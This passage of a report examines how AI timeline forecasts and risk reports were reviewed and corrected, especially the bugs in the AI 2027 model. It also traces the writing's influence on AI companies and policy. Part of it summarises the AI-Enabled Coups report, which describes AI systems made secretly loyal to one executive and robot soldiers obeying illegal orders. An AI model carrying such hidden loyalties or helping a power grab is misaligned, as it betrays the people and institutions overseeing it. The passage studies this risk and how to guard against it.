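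| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.4% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Separate probabilities for each premise show where people disagree, which a verdict of "accept" or "reject" would have hidden. Garfinkel and Kokotajlo differ somewhat on every premise, and the differences compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Thorstad's very low estimate comes mostly from two premises. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the rest.

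Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall because, like Soares, he distrusted the method. Splitting an argument into many steps can make the final estimate too low if people forget that each step becomes more likely once the earlier ones have happened. The superforecasters' survey therefore included a new question about this problem.

The reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's numbers before they chose their own. Aschenbrenner gave the same figure as Carlsmith for three premises, and four of the twelve reviewers matched Carlsmith's 80% for incentives. They may simply have agreed with him, but people often stay close to a number they have just read.

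In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't attribute the change to the reviews. Seven of the ten reviews he had published by then gave figures below his original 5%. The median of the ten was 2%, but two very high figures raised the mean to about 16%. The reviews could therefore support either raising or lowering his estimate, depending on how one combines them.

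He changed his view less in response to the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

Garfinkel's review shows what the reviewers contributed besides numbers. He found the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, but couldn't tell what counted as humanity losing power. He asked, for example, whether a world run by computer copies of human minds would qualify. Carlsmith replied that this depended on whether the copies counted as human and how deliberately people had handed over control. Garfinkel also wanted the report to distinguish more clearly between single, unified AI systems and large collections of interacting parts, which might be more like institutions than people. He suggested focusing on the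 unified systems and discussing the collections only briefly. Carlsmith called one of his points about this important and useful, but turned down a simpler definition of the dangerous systems because it would have included AI that can describe plans without pursuing any goal. The later arXiv version keeps Carlsmith's three-part definition.

### Economists on explosive growth

More academics read Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth before publication than would normally review a journal article. Davidson thanks four economists, including Charles Jones, for comments, and six other people for reviewing drafts in depth. Someone else checked the code. The six in-depth reviewers included Jakub Growiec and David Roodman. Roodman was Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy and the report assessed his growth model, so not all of the reviewers were independent.

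Davidson also directed readers to the published reviews, including one by Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University. Jones praised the report's balance but thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise had some precedent. Jones answered that the ratio depends on how slow growth used to be. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. It is more certain that growth rose by about three percentage points.

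Davidson accepted that he should rely less on the ratio. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 who reasoned as Jones did would have dismissed 3% growth, which later happened.

They also disagreed about bottlenecks. Jones calculated that income would rise by only 50% if AI made half of all economic tasks infinitely productive, while Davidson calculated that it would quadruple. Both results can come from the same formula for the maximum speed-up when labour or computers run short, 0.5^(1/*ρ*). Davidson used a *ρ* of −0.5, which he considered standard, while a 50% rise needs a *ρ* of about −1.7, meaning that the remaining tasks are much harder to replace. They therefore disagreed mainly about the value of *ρ*, which neither had measured for an economy with advanced AI.

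In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) put the chance of explosive growth this century at 10% or more. Jones, who commented on the report, declined to give a probability. A journal editor would have had to decide whether Davidson had answered Jones well enough to publish, but Open Philanthropy published the report and left readers to judge the exchange.

### The draft readers of *AI 2027*

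*AI 2027* had far more draft readers than either of these reports. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and worked on the project, said it had gone through the most intense round of feedback he had seen for any big piece of writing, with comments from dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, on dozens of revisions.

Most of this attention went to the story. After the pseudonymous critic titotal found serious flaws in the timelines model, another LessWrong user asked whether the reviewers had caught them. Habryka didn't know, and said that to find out he would have to look through all the comments on about ten versions in Google Docs.

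A member of the *AI 2027* team then explained more fully that the team had sent the description of the timelines model to everyone who received the later drafts of the story, but believed that almost none of them had looked at it. The team had also asked a few people, mainly forecasters at FutureSearch, to review the forecasts specifically, but it wanted them to estimate the model's inputs and didn't ask for feedback on the model's structure. Nobody raised titotal's criticisms. The team later listed FutureSearch as an author, so the people who had looked most closely were no longer outsiders.

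The team had put about 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the story. Habryka thought this reasonable because he saw the model as a rough check on whether the story was plausible. Kokotajlo gave it slightly more weight and said the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. But many readers cared most about the date, so the number of people who saw a draft was a poor guide to how well anyone had checked the model behind it.

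### How many errors referees find

Journal referees might have missed the flaws too. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the errors in the three papers. Short training courses helped only slightly. According to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*, no reviewer in studies with planted errors found every error, and some found none.

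Several referees together find more errors than one. If each independently finds 30% of the major errors, three will find about 66% between them. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are easier to see than others and referees tend to find the same ones. Adding readers helps only if they read the part that contains the error.

Referees can also be swayed by a paper's results. Emerson and colleagues gave reviewers two versions of an invented study with identical methods. Reviewers found more errors in the version reporting no effect than in the one with a positive result. Readers might similarly be more forgiving of a forecast if they already agree with its date.

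Specific questions seem to help reviewers. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared the usual journal review of 119 reports of medical trials with checks by junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial but had some online training and a checklist. The junior researchers correctly judged an average of 6.39 out of nine aspects of a trial's reporting, against 5.03 for the usual review. Reviewers using Open Philanthropy's questionnaire also had to consider each premise in turn, though nobody has tested whether this helped them find mistakes.

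All these tests used medical papers, where referees know the common errors and have standard lists to check against. Timeline models have no such lists, so referees might find an even smaller share of their errors. But a journal would have sent the *AI 2027* model to two or three people who had agreed to read it, which seems to be more than the team achieved by circulating it with the story.

Authors can also ask an AI system to review a draft. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71 of them, for about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together found 93. These results aren't directly comparable with the *BMJ* figures, because the papers and errors were different. Litvak also didn't measure how often the systems reported errors that weren't there. He ran the tests between March and June 2026, so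 newer models may well do better.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of planted errors they found, so the choice of system matters a great deal. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all places where he had deleted something the paper needed. Forecasters face a similar risk, because their models can be free of arithmetical mistakes and still leave out something that would move the predicted date by years.

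### Independence, blocking and records

Journal review is more independent, because an editor chooses the referees and neither the author nor the author's employer can overrule the choice. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and also chose his reviewers. One of them, Garfinkel, had already read earlier drafts and discussed them with Carlsmith, who thanks him in the report. Even so, Open Philanthropy used more reviewers than a journal would have, including some who disagreed with Carlsmith in each direction. The *AI 2027* team chose its own readers and could decide which comments to act on.

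None of these reviewers could stop publication. Carlsmith's draft had been public for months before the reviews appeared, and Davidson could publish even though Jones remained unconvinced. A journal can require changes before it publishes a paper, though an author who refuses can try another journal or post the paper online.

The reviews of Carlsmith's report left a better record than most journal reviews do, because anyone can read the objections and many of his replies. Journals usually keep referees' reports private, so readers learn that a paper passed but not what the referees doubted. The drawback of this openness is that some people will only criticise in private. An academic economist who reviewed the report refused to let Open Philanthropy publish the review in this form, and two other reviewers agreed only if they were not named.

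## How outside readers found errors in published timeline models

Draft readers of *AI 2027* missed several mistakes in its timelines model. Two outsiders found many of them within about three months of its publication in April 2025. Peter Johnson raised his objections directly with the authors. A computational physicist who writes as titotal then published a critique almost as long as the model's write-up. Fixing the mistakes moved the model's median date by more than two years.

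### The two methods

Lifland and Jurkovic set a demanding standard for the superhuman coder. A company would have to be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. They used two methods to estimate when such a system would arrive.

The simpler method extends METR's trend in time horizons. It starts from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but about every three and a half months from 2024 onwards. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a median doubling time of four and a half months.

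Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about ten years on tasks like METR's, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Both counted in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year. Starting from 15 minutes, it takes about 16 doublings to reach Lifland's target and about ten to reach Jurkovic's. If every doubling takes four and a half months, models would reach Lifland's target in spring 2031 and Jurkovic's at the start of 2029.

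The model gave much earlier dates because Lifland and Jurkovic made two further assumptions. They put a 40–45% chance on each doubling taking less time than the one before, and they assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. They also added about four months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they have released. Lifland's median was August 2027, almost four years earlier than the date from the simple calculation.

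Lifland put more weight on the other method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR built. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human's average score on these tasks. They then estimated how long it would take to overcome each remaining difference between the benchmark and real work at an AI company. The table gives their median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

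| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic tests and clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Doing all this cheaply and fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
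| Anything the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

This method gave Lifland a median of December 2028. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*, written by professional forecasters, used the same method and got January 2032. The forecasters expected AI to have far more trouble with work that nobody can check automatically.

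### A curve that always reaches infinity

In June 2025, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* focused on the simpler method. Its biggest objection was to the superexponential case, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic had described this curve in words, so titotal worked out the equation.

Let *T*₀ be the time the first doubling takes and *a* the fraction by which each later one is shorter. The first *n* doublings then take

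*t* = *T*₀ × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*) ÷ *a*

If the time horizon starts at *H*₀, it is *H*₀ × 2^*n* after *n* doublings. Solving the first equation for *n* and putting the result into the second gives the time horizon at any time *t*:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − *a* × *t* ÷ *T*₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − *a*))

With *a* at 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. As *t* approaches *T*₀ ÷ *a*, the bracket shrinks to zero, so raising it to this negative power gives a result that grows without limit. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029. When titotal used the formula to calculate a time horizon for 2030, the result contained the square root of a negative number.

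The next table compares this curve with steady doubling, starting from 15 minutes and leaving out any help from AI.

| Months from the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 44 | 220 hours | 9 million working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The starting horizon, *H*₀, has no effect on when the curve reaches infinity. An AI could start with a time horizon of a nanosecond and need one of a trillion years, and it would still reach that within 45 months. A Reddit user called mambo-12345 changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. That date should have been much later, because an AI that can only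 do what a person does in 15 billionths of a second can't do anything useful.

The date of infinity depends only on *T*₀, the length of the first doubling, and *a*, the fraction by which each later doubling shortens. With *a* at 10%, Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% range for *T*₀, 2.5 to 9 months, puts the date 25 to 90 months away. If *T*₀ is 4.5 months, the date is 45 months away, but changing *a* to 5% would delay it to 90 months and changing it to 20% would bring it forward to 22.5. Every superexponential run used exactly 10%. Lifland later told the podcaster Daniel Filan that the team had picked a number that seemed about right (*50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan, 2026).

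One of the supplement's arguments for the curve in fact counted against it. Companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training them, with a delay of about a month for Grok 3 compared with a rumoured seven for GPT-4. Lifland and Jurkovic took this as support for accelerating progress. But when the delay shrinks, progress measured by release dates looks faster than it was. If a company releases two models a year apart, the first seven months after training and the second only a month after, it finished training them 18 months apart. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

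### The speed-up from AI research

Both methods assumed that AI was already helping researchers a little and would help them much more by the time a superhuman coder arrived. With Lifland's medians, AI made progress in algorithms 1.1 times as fast at the start of the simulation and 8.5 times as fast at the end. The code filled in the values between them with

1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^*x*

where *x* is the share of the way to a superhuman coder.

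titotal tested this part of the model with a backcast, which means running a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces the known past. With Jurkovic's inputs, the speed of AI progress in 2022 came out at around 0.6, and titotal calculated that progress in 2025 would have been 66% faster than it was then. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made progress in algorithms only 3–30% faster. A multiplier below 1 also makes no sense here, because 1 is supposed to mean that researchers get no help from AI.

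titotal concluded that nobody had justified the equation. Lifland found a more ordinary explanation, which was a bug. He had meant to apply the exponential growth only to the part of the multiplier above 1:

1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^*x*

The intended formula can't fall below 1, however far back anyone runs it. The two formulas agree at the start and the end but differ in between. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the published code multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by 3.06, while the intended formula multiplies it by 1.87. Correcting the bug moves the median forecast for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

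The write-up described the speed-up in general terms that fit both formulas, so a reader could have studied it for a long time without noticing the problem. titotal found it by reading the code and running it in a direction its authors hadn't tried.

### The unused fit and the public graph

Lifland and Jurkovic had also drawn an S-shaped curve through AI's past scores on RE-Bench, which suggested that AI would reach the target score between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal couldn't find this calculation in the simulation code. The code used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, which were September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Lifland said the curve had informed these ranges.

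The S-shaped curve was weak evidence because Lifland and Jurkovic had to assume where it would level off, and they put the ceiling at about 2.0, well above the target score of 1.5. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, AI's scores were already close to their maximum, so AI would never reach the target. titotal didn't believe that result either, and Lifland and Jurkovic could answer that known solutions already score above that maximum. But the result shows that the data were not enough to determine where the curve would level off.

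titotal also made a mistake here. The first version of the critique accused the authors of leaving their chosen date ranges out of the write-up, and called this probably its most clear-cut falsehood. The ranges were there, in a table that titotal had overlooked. titotal added a correction and apologised for the word "falsehood", but still thought that the write-up gave readers the impression that the curve fed into the simulation.

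More people probably saw the next problem, because it was in a graph on the *AI 2027* website. The graph showed past AI models' time horizons and a curve rising steeply to a superhuman coder in early 2027. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the simulation used 10%. The graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the curve less well. Lifland confirmed that the curve didn't come from the timelines model and was only meant to give a rough idea of it.

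By then Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo had both plotted newly released models on versions of this graph and noted that they fitted, though Kokotajlo said it was far too early to be sure. After titotal complained, Lifland picked out the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does, and compared them with the graph. He agreed that the graph didn't represent those simulations well.

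The authors later found another bug in the graph themselves. The code shortened each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon, when it should have shortened each doubling of the time horizon itself. They also noticed that the published curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model. This made new AI models look less impressive than they would have next to the real forecast, and so made the evidence for the authors' view look slightly weaker than it was. Still, anyone who tested the model by comparing new results with the graph was using the wrong curve.

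### Six curves through the same data

Even a model without bugs would have had little data to work with, because METR had measured only 11 AI systems. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to those data, each with three adjustable parameters, and saw almost no difference in how well they fitted. By 2030, the time horizon is infinite on one curve and a few months on the other.

titotal then drew six curves, each with a story to justify it, and read off when each would reach Jurkovic's and Lifland's targets.

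| Story | Jurkovic's target | Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues at a steady rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently, as it has since 2019 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
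| Growth levels off soon | Never | Never |

titotal didn't endorse any of the six. To prefer one, a forecaster has to decide whether the recent acceleration will last, whether the oldest measurements count and whether growth will hit a ceiling. METR's data couldn't answer these questions in 2025, and adding more parameters to the model would not have helped.

The forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it could have appeared on their own blog, but they drew a different conclusion from it. They argued that if many curves fit the data, a forecaster has to rely partly on arguments about which kind of growth makes sense, and they thought they had good arguments for their choice.

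### Peter Johnson's corrections

Johnson pointed out before titotal did that the starting time horizon hardly affected the model's results. Lifland at first defended the results, then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low, and the two discussed the problem. Johnson never wrote a long post, and his criticisms are far less well known than titotal's.

Johnson also thought the authors had counted some evidence twice. They cited the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 as a reason to expect ever shorter doublings. But they separately assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which could explain the faster growth by itself. If it did, the same growth couldn't also be evidence that doublings naturally get shorter.

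Lifland updated the model in May 2025 and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change, though he noted that Johnson might not agree with all of them. The most important change was to account for diminishing returns. In the original model, if AI made researchers twice as productive, software improved twice as fast from then on. As Lifland explained to Filan, this ignores that the easy improvements get used up. An AI a million times as productive as people today would still achieve very little if algorithms were already almost as good as they can be.

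Suppose, for example, that a company has done ten years' worth of research, and software doubles in efficiency each time the total amount of research doubles. AI then makes the company ten times as productive. The next doubling needs ten more years' worth of research, which now takes one year. The two doublings after that take two years and four years, because each needs twice as much research as the one before. Without diminishing returns, each doubling would take one year, so the three doublings would take three years instead of seven.

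Accounting for diminishing returns delayed the median by 13 months in the simpler method and eight in the other. Another change delayed the simpler method's median by about five months. The old version fixed at the start of each simulation whether doublings would get shorter, while the new version let the shortening begin later and made it more likely at longer time horizons. The remaining changes had small effects, some of which cancelled out.

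The May update moved Lifland's median in the simpler method back 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029. Fixing the bug that titotal found moved it further, to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These changes include the effect of a few small improvements that did not come from outside readers.

The less famous critic therefore changed the date about twice as much, so the attention a criticism received was a poor guide to its effect on the forecast. titotal's work still explained the model to the public better than the original write-up had, and it exposed the misleading graph.

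The corrected median was also very close to the 2030 median that Lifland had given as his own in April 2025. His estimate was later than either method's because he expected factors missing from the model to cause delays. He was right that the model's dates were too early, though this was partly because of mistakes in the model itself.

### The authors' reply

AI Futures Project answered titotal briefly in June 2025 and in detail near the end of the year, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It had advertised rewards for finding mistakes and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. It accepted that the model had contained outright errors but rejected titotal's verdict that the model was bad.

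| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| The speed-up formula backcasts badly | Accepted. A bug caused most of the problem |
| Shorter release delays don't support accelerating growth | Accepted, and the argument removed |
| The RE-Bench step adds nothing | Mostly accepted. The later model leaves it out |
| The public graph didn't come from the model | Accepted, but less serious than titotal thought |
| The "exponential" case also accelerates once AI helps with research | Accepted as a problem of wording, and clarified |
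| The starting time horizon barely matters | Rejected. A lower start should go with slower doubling |
| The model is too complicated for so few data points | Mostly rejected. Forecasters would otherwise have to allow for the missing factors by intuition |
| The superexponential case gets too much weight | Rejected. It should have had more |

Their answer about the starting horizon makes sense if the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. In that case, lowering the starting horizon also requires a slower first doubling. Going from one millisecond to 15 minutes takes almost 20 doublings. If each takes 10% less time than the last, and the doubling that begins at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, then the first takes about three years. The horizon would reach infinity about 30 years after the one-millisecond start, instead of 45 months.

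This answers the objection about nanoseconds but doesn't make the forecast more reliable. The date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends on the current doubling time and how quickly doublings get shorter, and both were partly guesses. The original simulation also let users change the starting horizon without warning them to change anything else.

Lifland gave the superexponential case a 45% chance in April 2025 and a 90% chance by the time of his interview with Filan. Neither of his two main arguments for it relies much on the recent acceleration.

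His first argument depends on what a time horizon measures. titotal had objected that an infinite time horizon would mean completing tasks that take a person forever. The authors replied that an AI only has to be better than people at tasks of every length. If it is, no task is long enough to bring its success rate below 80%, and its time horizon has no limit. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with finite computing power, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

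Filan pointed out that METR times only the people who succeed at a task. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a task, and that person needs an hour. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time is far better at it than almost everyone, but METR's method would count this as a failure to reach a one-hour time horizon. So an AI could beat nearly all people and still have a finite measured horizon. Lifland answered that he prefers a definition in which the person always finishes eventually, and that some future AI will beat the best human at practically every task anyway.

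The second argument is that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning, splitting up a problem and noticing mistakes. An AI that can manage a 1,000-year project probably needs to learn little more to manage a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require many separate pieces of knowledge. Lifland tried to estimate the size of this effect without first checking what his numbers would imply for the model. His answers implied that each doubling needs about 7% less progress than the last when he compared tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and about 30% less when he compared weeks with years.

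Lifland's arguments are reasonable, but the first only shows that growth has to speed up before the time horizon becomes infinite. The speed-up could happen after AI has passed the ten-year target, too late to affect the forecast. Lifland expects a gradual change because a sudden jump from steady growth to infinity seems odd to him. His numbers for the second argument come from his own experience with coding projects, and he says they are not strong evidence.

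Fixing the speed-up bug also made the superexponential curve fit METR's past measurements much better and the exponential curve fit them worse. The authors admitted that this was largely luck, because they hadn't tested either curve against the past before publishing, which would have revealed the bug. Their later AI Futures Model gives more weight to superexponential growth but still predicted later dates when it came out, mainly because it assumes less help from AI before coding is fully automated.

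### Errors in other forecasts

The errors in the *AI 2027* model mostly made its forecast too early, but other models have erred in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project says that correcting the inputs to Davidson's takeoff model makes its median forecast about ten years earlier, a change more than four times as large as the 27-month correction to the *AI 2027* model. However, the project makes this claim in a single sentence while defending its own work, and doesn't list the inputs or the effect of correcting each one. Some of the inputs may also have been reasonable guesses in 2023 that later events showed to be wrong.

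Kokotajlo gives another example from a forecast by Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI. Sanders's median estimate of the computing power needed to run transformative AI was between 100 million and 10 billion times what GPT-4 needed. Kokotajlo said in the comments that this was far too high. An overestimate that large would make transformative AI look much further off than it is, because it would seem too expensive to run. Kokotajlo describes the discussion that followed as productive and pleasant.

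These cases don't show which kind of error is more common. People are more likely to check a forecast closely if they dislike it, and *AI 2027* attracted unusually many readers who thought its date was absurd. Mistakes in cautious forecasts may go unnoticed for longer because fewer people are motivated to look for them.

### How the corrections happened and who saw them

Open code made the biggest difference. The simulation was about 300 lines long and anyone could download it, so Johnson, titotal and the Reddit user could change an input and see how the output changed. Readers who had only the write-up could have argued with the assumptions, but they would not have found the bug in the speed-up formula or noticed that the code ignored the RE-Bench curve.

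The authors were also easy to reach. Lifland read titotal's critique for factual errors before it came out and ran new simulations in response to questions. titotal, who had pestered the team about the graph for weeks, described them as generally helpful and kind. A journal would normally have sent a critic's letter through an editor, and a reply could have taken months. But nobody could make Lifland and his colleagues answer, and their detailed reply still took about six months.

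Nearly all the documented corrections to the *AI 2027* timelines model came from two volunteers. One of them, titotal, worked on it in spare time, had no special expertise in AI, and at first hoped the forecast would fail and be forgotten. The $500 titotal received was welcome but too little to pay for an article of that length with about a dozen original graphs. Lifland told Filan he was disappointed by how little good work had built on *AI 2027*, given how much attention it got. A less well-known forecast might not have attracted either volunteer.

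The corrections spread well among people who write and read such forecasts. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz recommended titotal's critique to his newsletter's readers and praised the effort behind it. In the forum copy of his post, he mentions that LessWrong users had given the critique 273 points, more than any of his own posts had ever received.

The original audience was much larger. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched one interview with its authors. The technical supplement now includes the May results beside the April ones, a note explaining the bug, and a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment. But most visitors had come for the story and probably never opened the supplement. Someone who had only seen a video about *AI 2027* had no particular reason to look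 for a correction.

The story still has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. Lifland told Filan that the team made few changes to the story when its model gave different dates, because even before publication, moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Lifland could fix the model by editing a few lines of code, but most readers knew the forecast only through the story.

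## How the writing reached AI companies, governments and the press

A few readers of *AI 2027* had real power over AI policy. Showing that such people read a forecast is much easier than showing that it changed what they did. An author's claim of influence is weak evidence, especially in a funding application. A citation in an official document is better evidence, though officials also cite work that supports what they had already decided. Decision-makers sometimes say publicly what they have read, but rarely what they would have done otherwise.

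### Writers who took company and government jobs

Companies have sometimes hired the writers. In 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that forecast five years of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that OpenAI hired him about a year later, but doesn't quote anyone at OpenAI on whether the post was the reason. The job limited what he could say in public, and a promised sequel, *AI 2027*, appeared only after he had left.

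Two writers, Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had defended Cotra's timelines report, and Carlsmith had estimated the risk from power-seeking AI. In a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, Carlsmith said he had helped write the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's AI.

Newsletter writers have also gone into government. Dean Ball, who wrote a newsletter on AI policy, joined the White House in 2025 and became the lead writer of its AI Action Plan. Such moves give writers a chance to use their ideas, but they don't show which ones their colleagues accepted.

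### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Forethought has made fairly specific claims about its influence, so outsiders can check some of them. Several involve *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

Today even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A head of state might replace them with AI systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI company might build systems that appear to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to their maker. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan a takeover or hack into military robots.

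An executive could make a company's AI systems loyal to them without anyone else knowing. The executive would first replace the company's engineers with obedient AI systems, then order these to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might eventually control military robots. Davidson and his co-authors calculate that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, one company could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Because AI can work about five times as many hours as a person, these copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

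A coup could also result from careless design. In one of the report's scenarios, a government under pressure from a foreign rival buys robot soldiers that follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified which takes priority, so the robots obey some illegal orders. They might not need to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

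Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to add rules against helping with coups to their model specifications, which describe how a company wants its AI to behave. They also want companies to put such rules into government contracts, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to the best models with several independent groups. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But some would be hard for one person to remove, and a leader who never sees a clear opportunity might never attempt a coup.

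Serhat, the commenter who criticised Forethought's intelligence-explosion paper, had a similar complaint about this one. It describes plausible threats, but Serhat wanted evidence of how likely each one is and asked how anyone could test whether the safeguards work. Governments and companies could reasonably adopt cheap safeguards without that evidence but would need it to decide how much to spend on this risk rather than others.

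### Company plans and the 80,000 Hours ranking

Forethought says on its Manifund page that its research "has already fed into AI companies' plans". Further down, it says only that it is advising staff at leading AI companies on how to reduce some of the risks. It doesn't name a company or a plan. It also says that its research "helped to catalyze" a venture capital fund, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, and elsewhere makes the stronger claim that the research "led to" the fund's creation. Private advice leaves little public record, so an outsider can't confirm these claims or rule them out.

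Statements by people at the companies are better evidence. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, wrote that the research on coups seemed "somewhat influential", though he was partly passing on other people's opinions. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, commented on the same page that Forethought had been one of the biggest influences on his own research and had led him to several areas he hadn't previously considered or prioritised. He didn't name the areas, so his comment supports Forethought's general claim but not a particular effect of the coups report.

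The effect on 80,000 Hours is much better documented. In April 2025, the month the report came out, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI because it thought companies might plausibly develop artificial general intelligence by 2030. It was therefore looking for problems that such AI might cause. Two months later, in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it announced that it had added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its ranking. The announcement describes secret loyalties but doesn't mention Forethought.

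80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, the first article on the new entry, recommends the coups report and an interview with Davidson. The organisation's current ranking page lists Forethought among the groups whose research and advice it mainly relies on. Forethought says its research was, according to 80,000 Hours, one of the main influences on the new ranking.

Hadshar (2025), who co-wrote the coups report with two others, then wrote an expanded article for 80,000 Hours, which updated it in December. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* rates the problem "highest priority". The article and the coups report share a caption, word for word, about secret loyalties passing from one generation of AI to the next.

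The report almost certainly influenced the ranking, but 80,000 Hours had close ties to Forethought. MacAskill, one of Forethought's leaders, co-founded 80,000 Hours, and one of the report's authors later wrote 80,000 Hours' article on the problem. 80,000 Hours had also covered similar ground before under the heading "stable totalitarianism". Forethought mainly gave the subject more specific scenarios and helped move it up the list.

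The ranking may in turn affect where people work and who gets funding. When Hadshar announced the article on the Effective Altruism Forum in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a commenter from Coefficient Giving replied that people with plans to work on the problem could apply to his team for money to change careers. The article was more cautious, saying that for now most people should keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because the subject was so new and bad plans could backfire.

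### Rules against power grabs in AI constitutions

Nine months after the coups report, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, the document instructs Claude to refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives much the same reason as Forethought. People who seized power in the past needed many others to help them, and AI could remove that need unless it refuses to help.

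Two people who worked on the constitution knew Forethought's research on the subject. In the web version, *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic credits Amanda Askell as the main author and Carlsmith with writing significant parts of many sections. Carlsmith had praised the coups report on Forethought's fundraising page a few months earlier. Karnofsky also contributed to the constitution, and Hadshar thanked him, among others, for help with the 80,000 Hours article.

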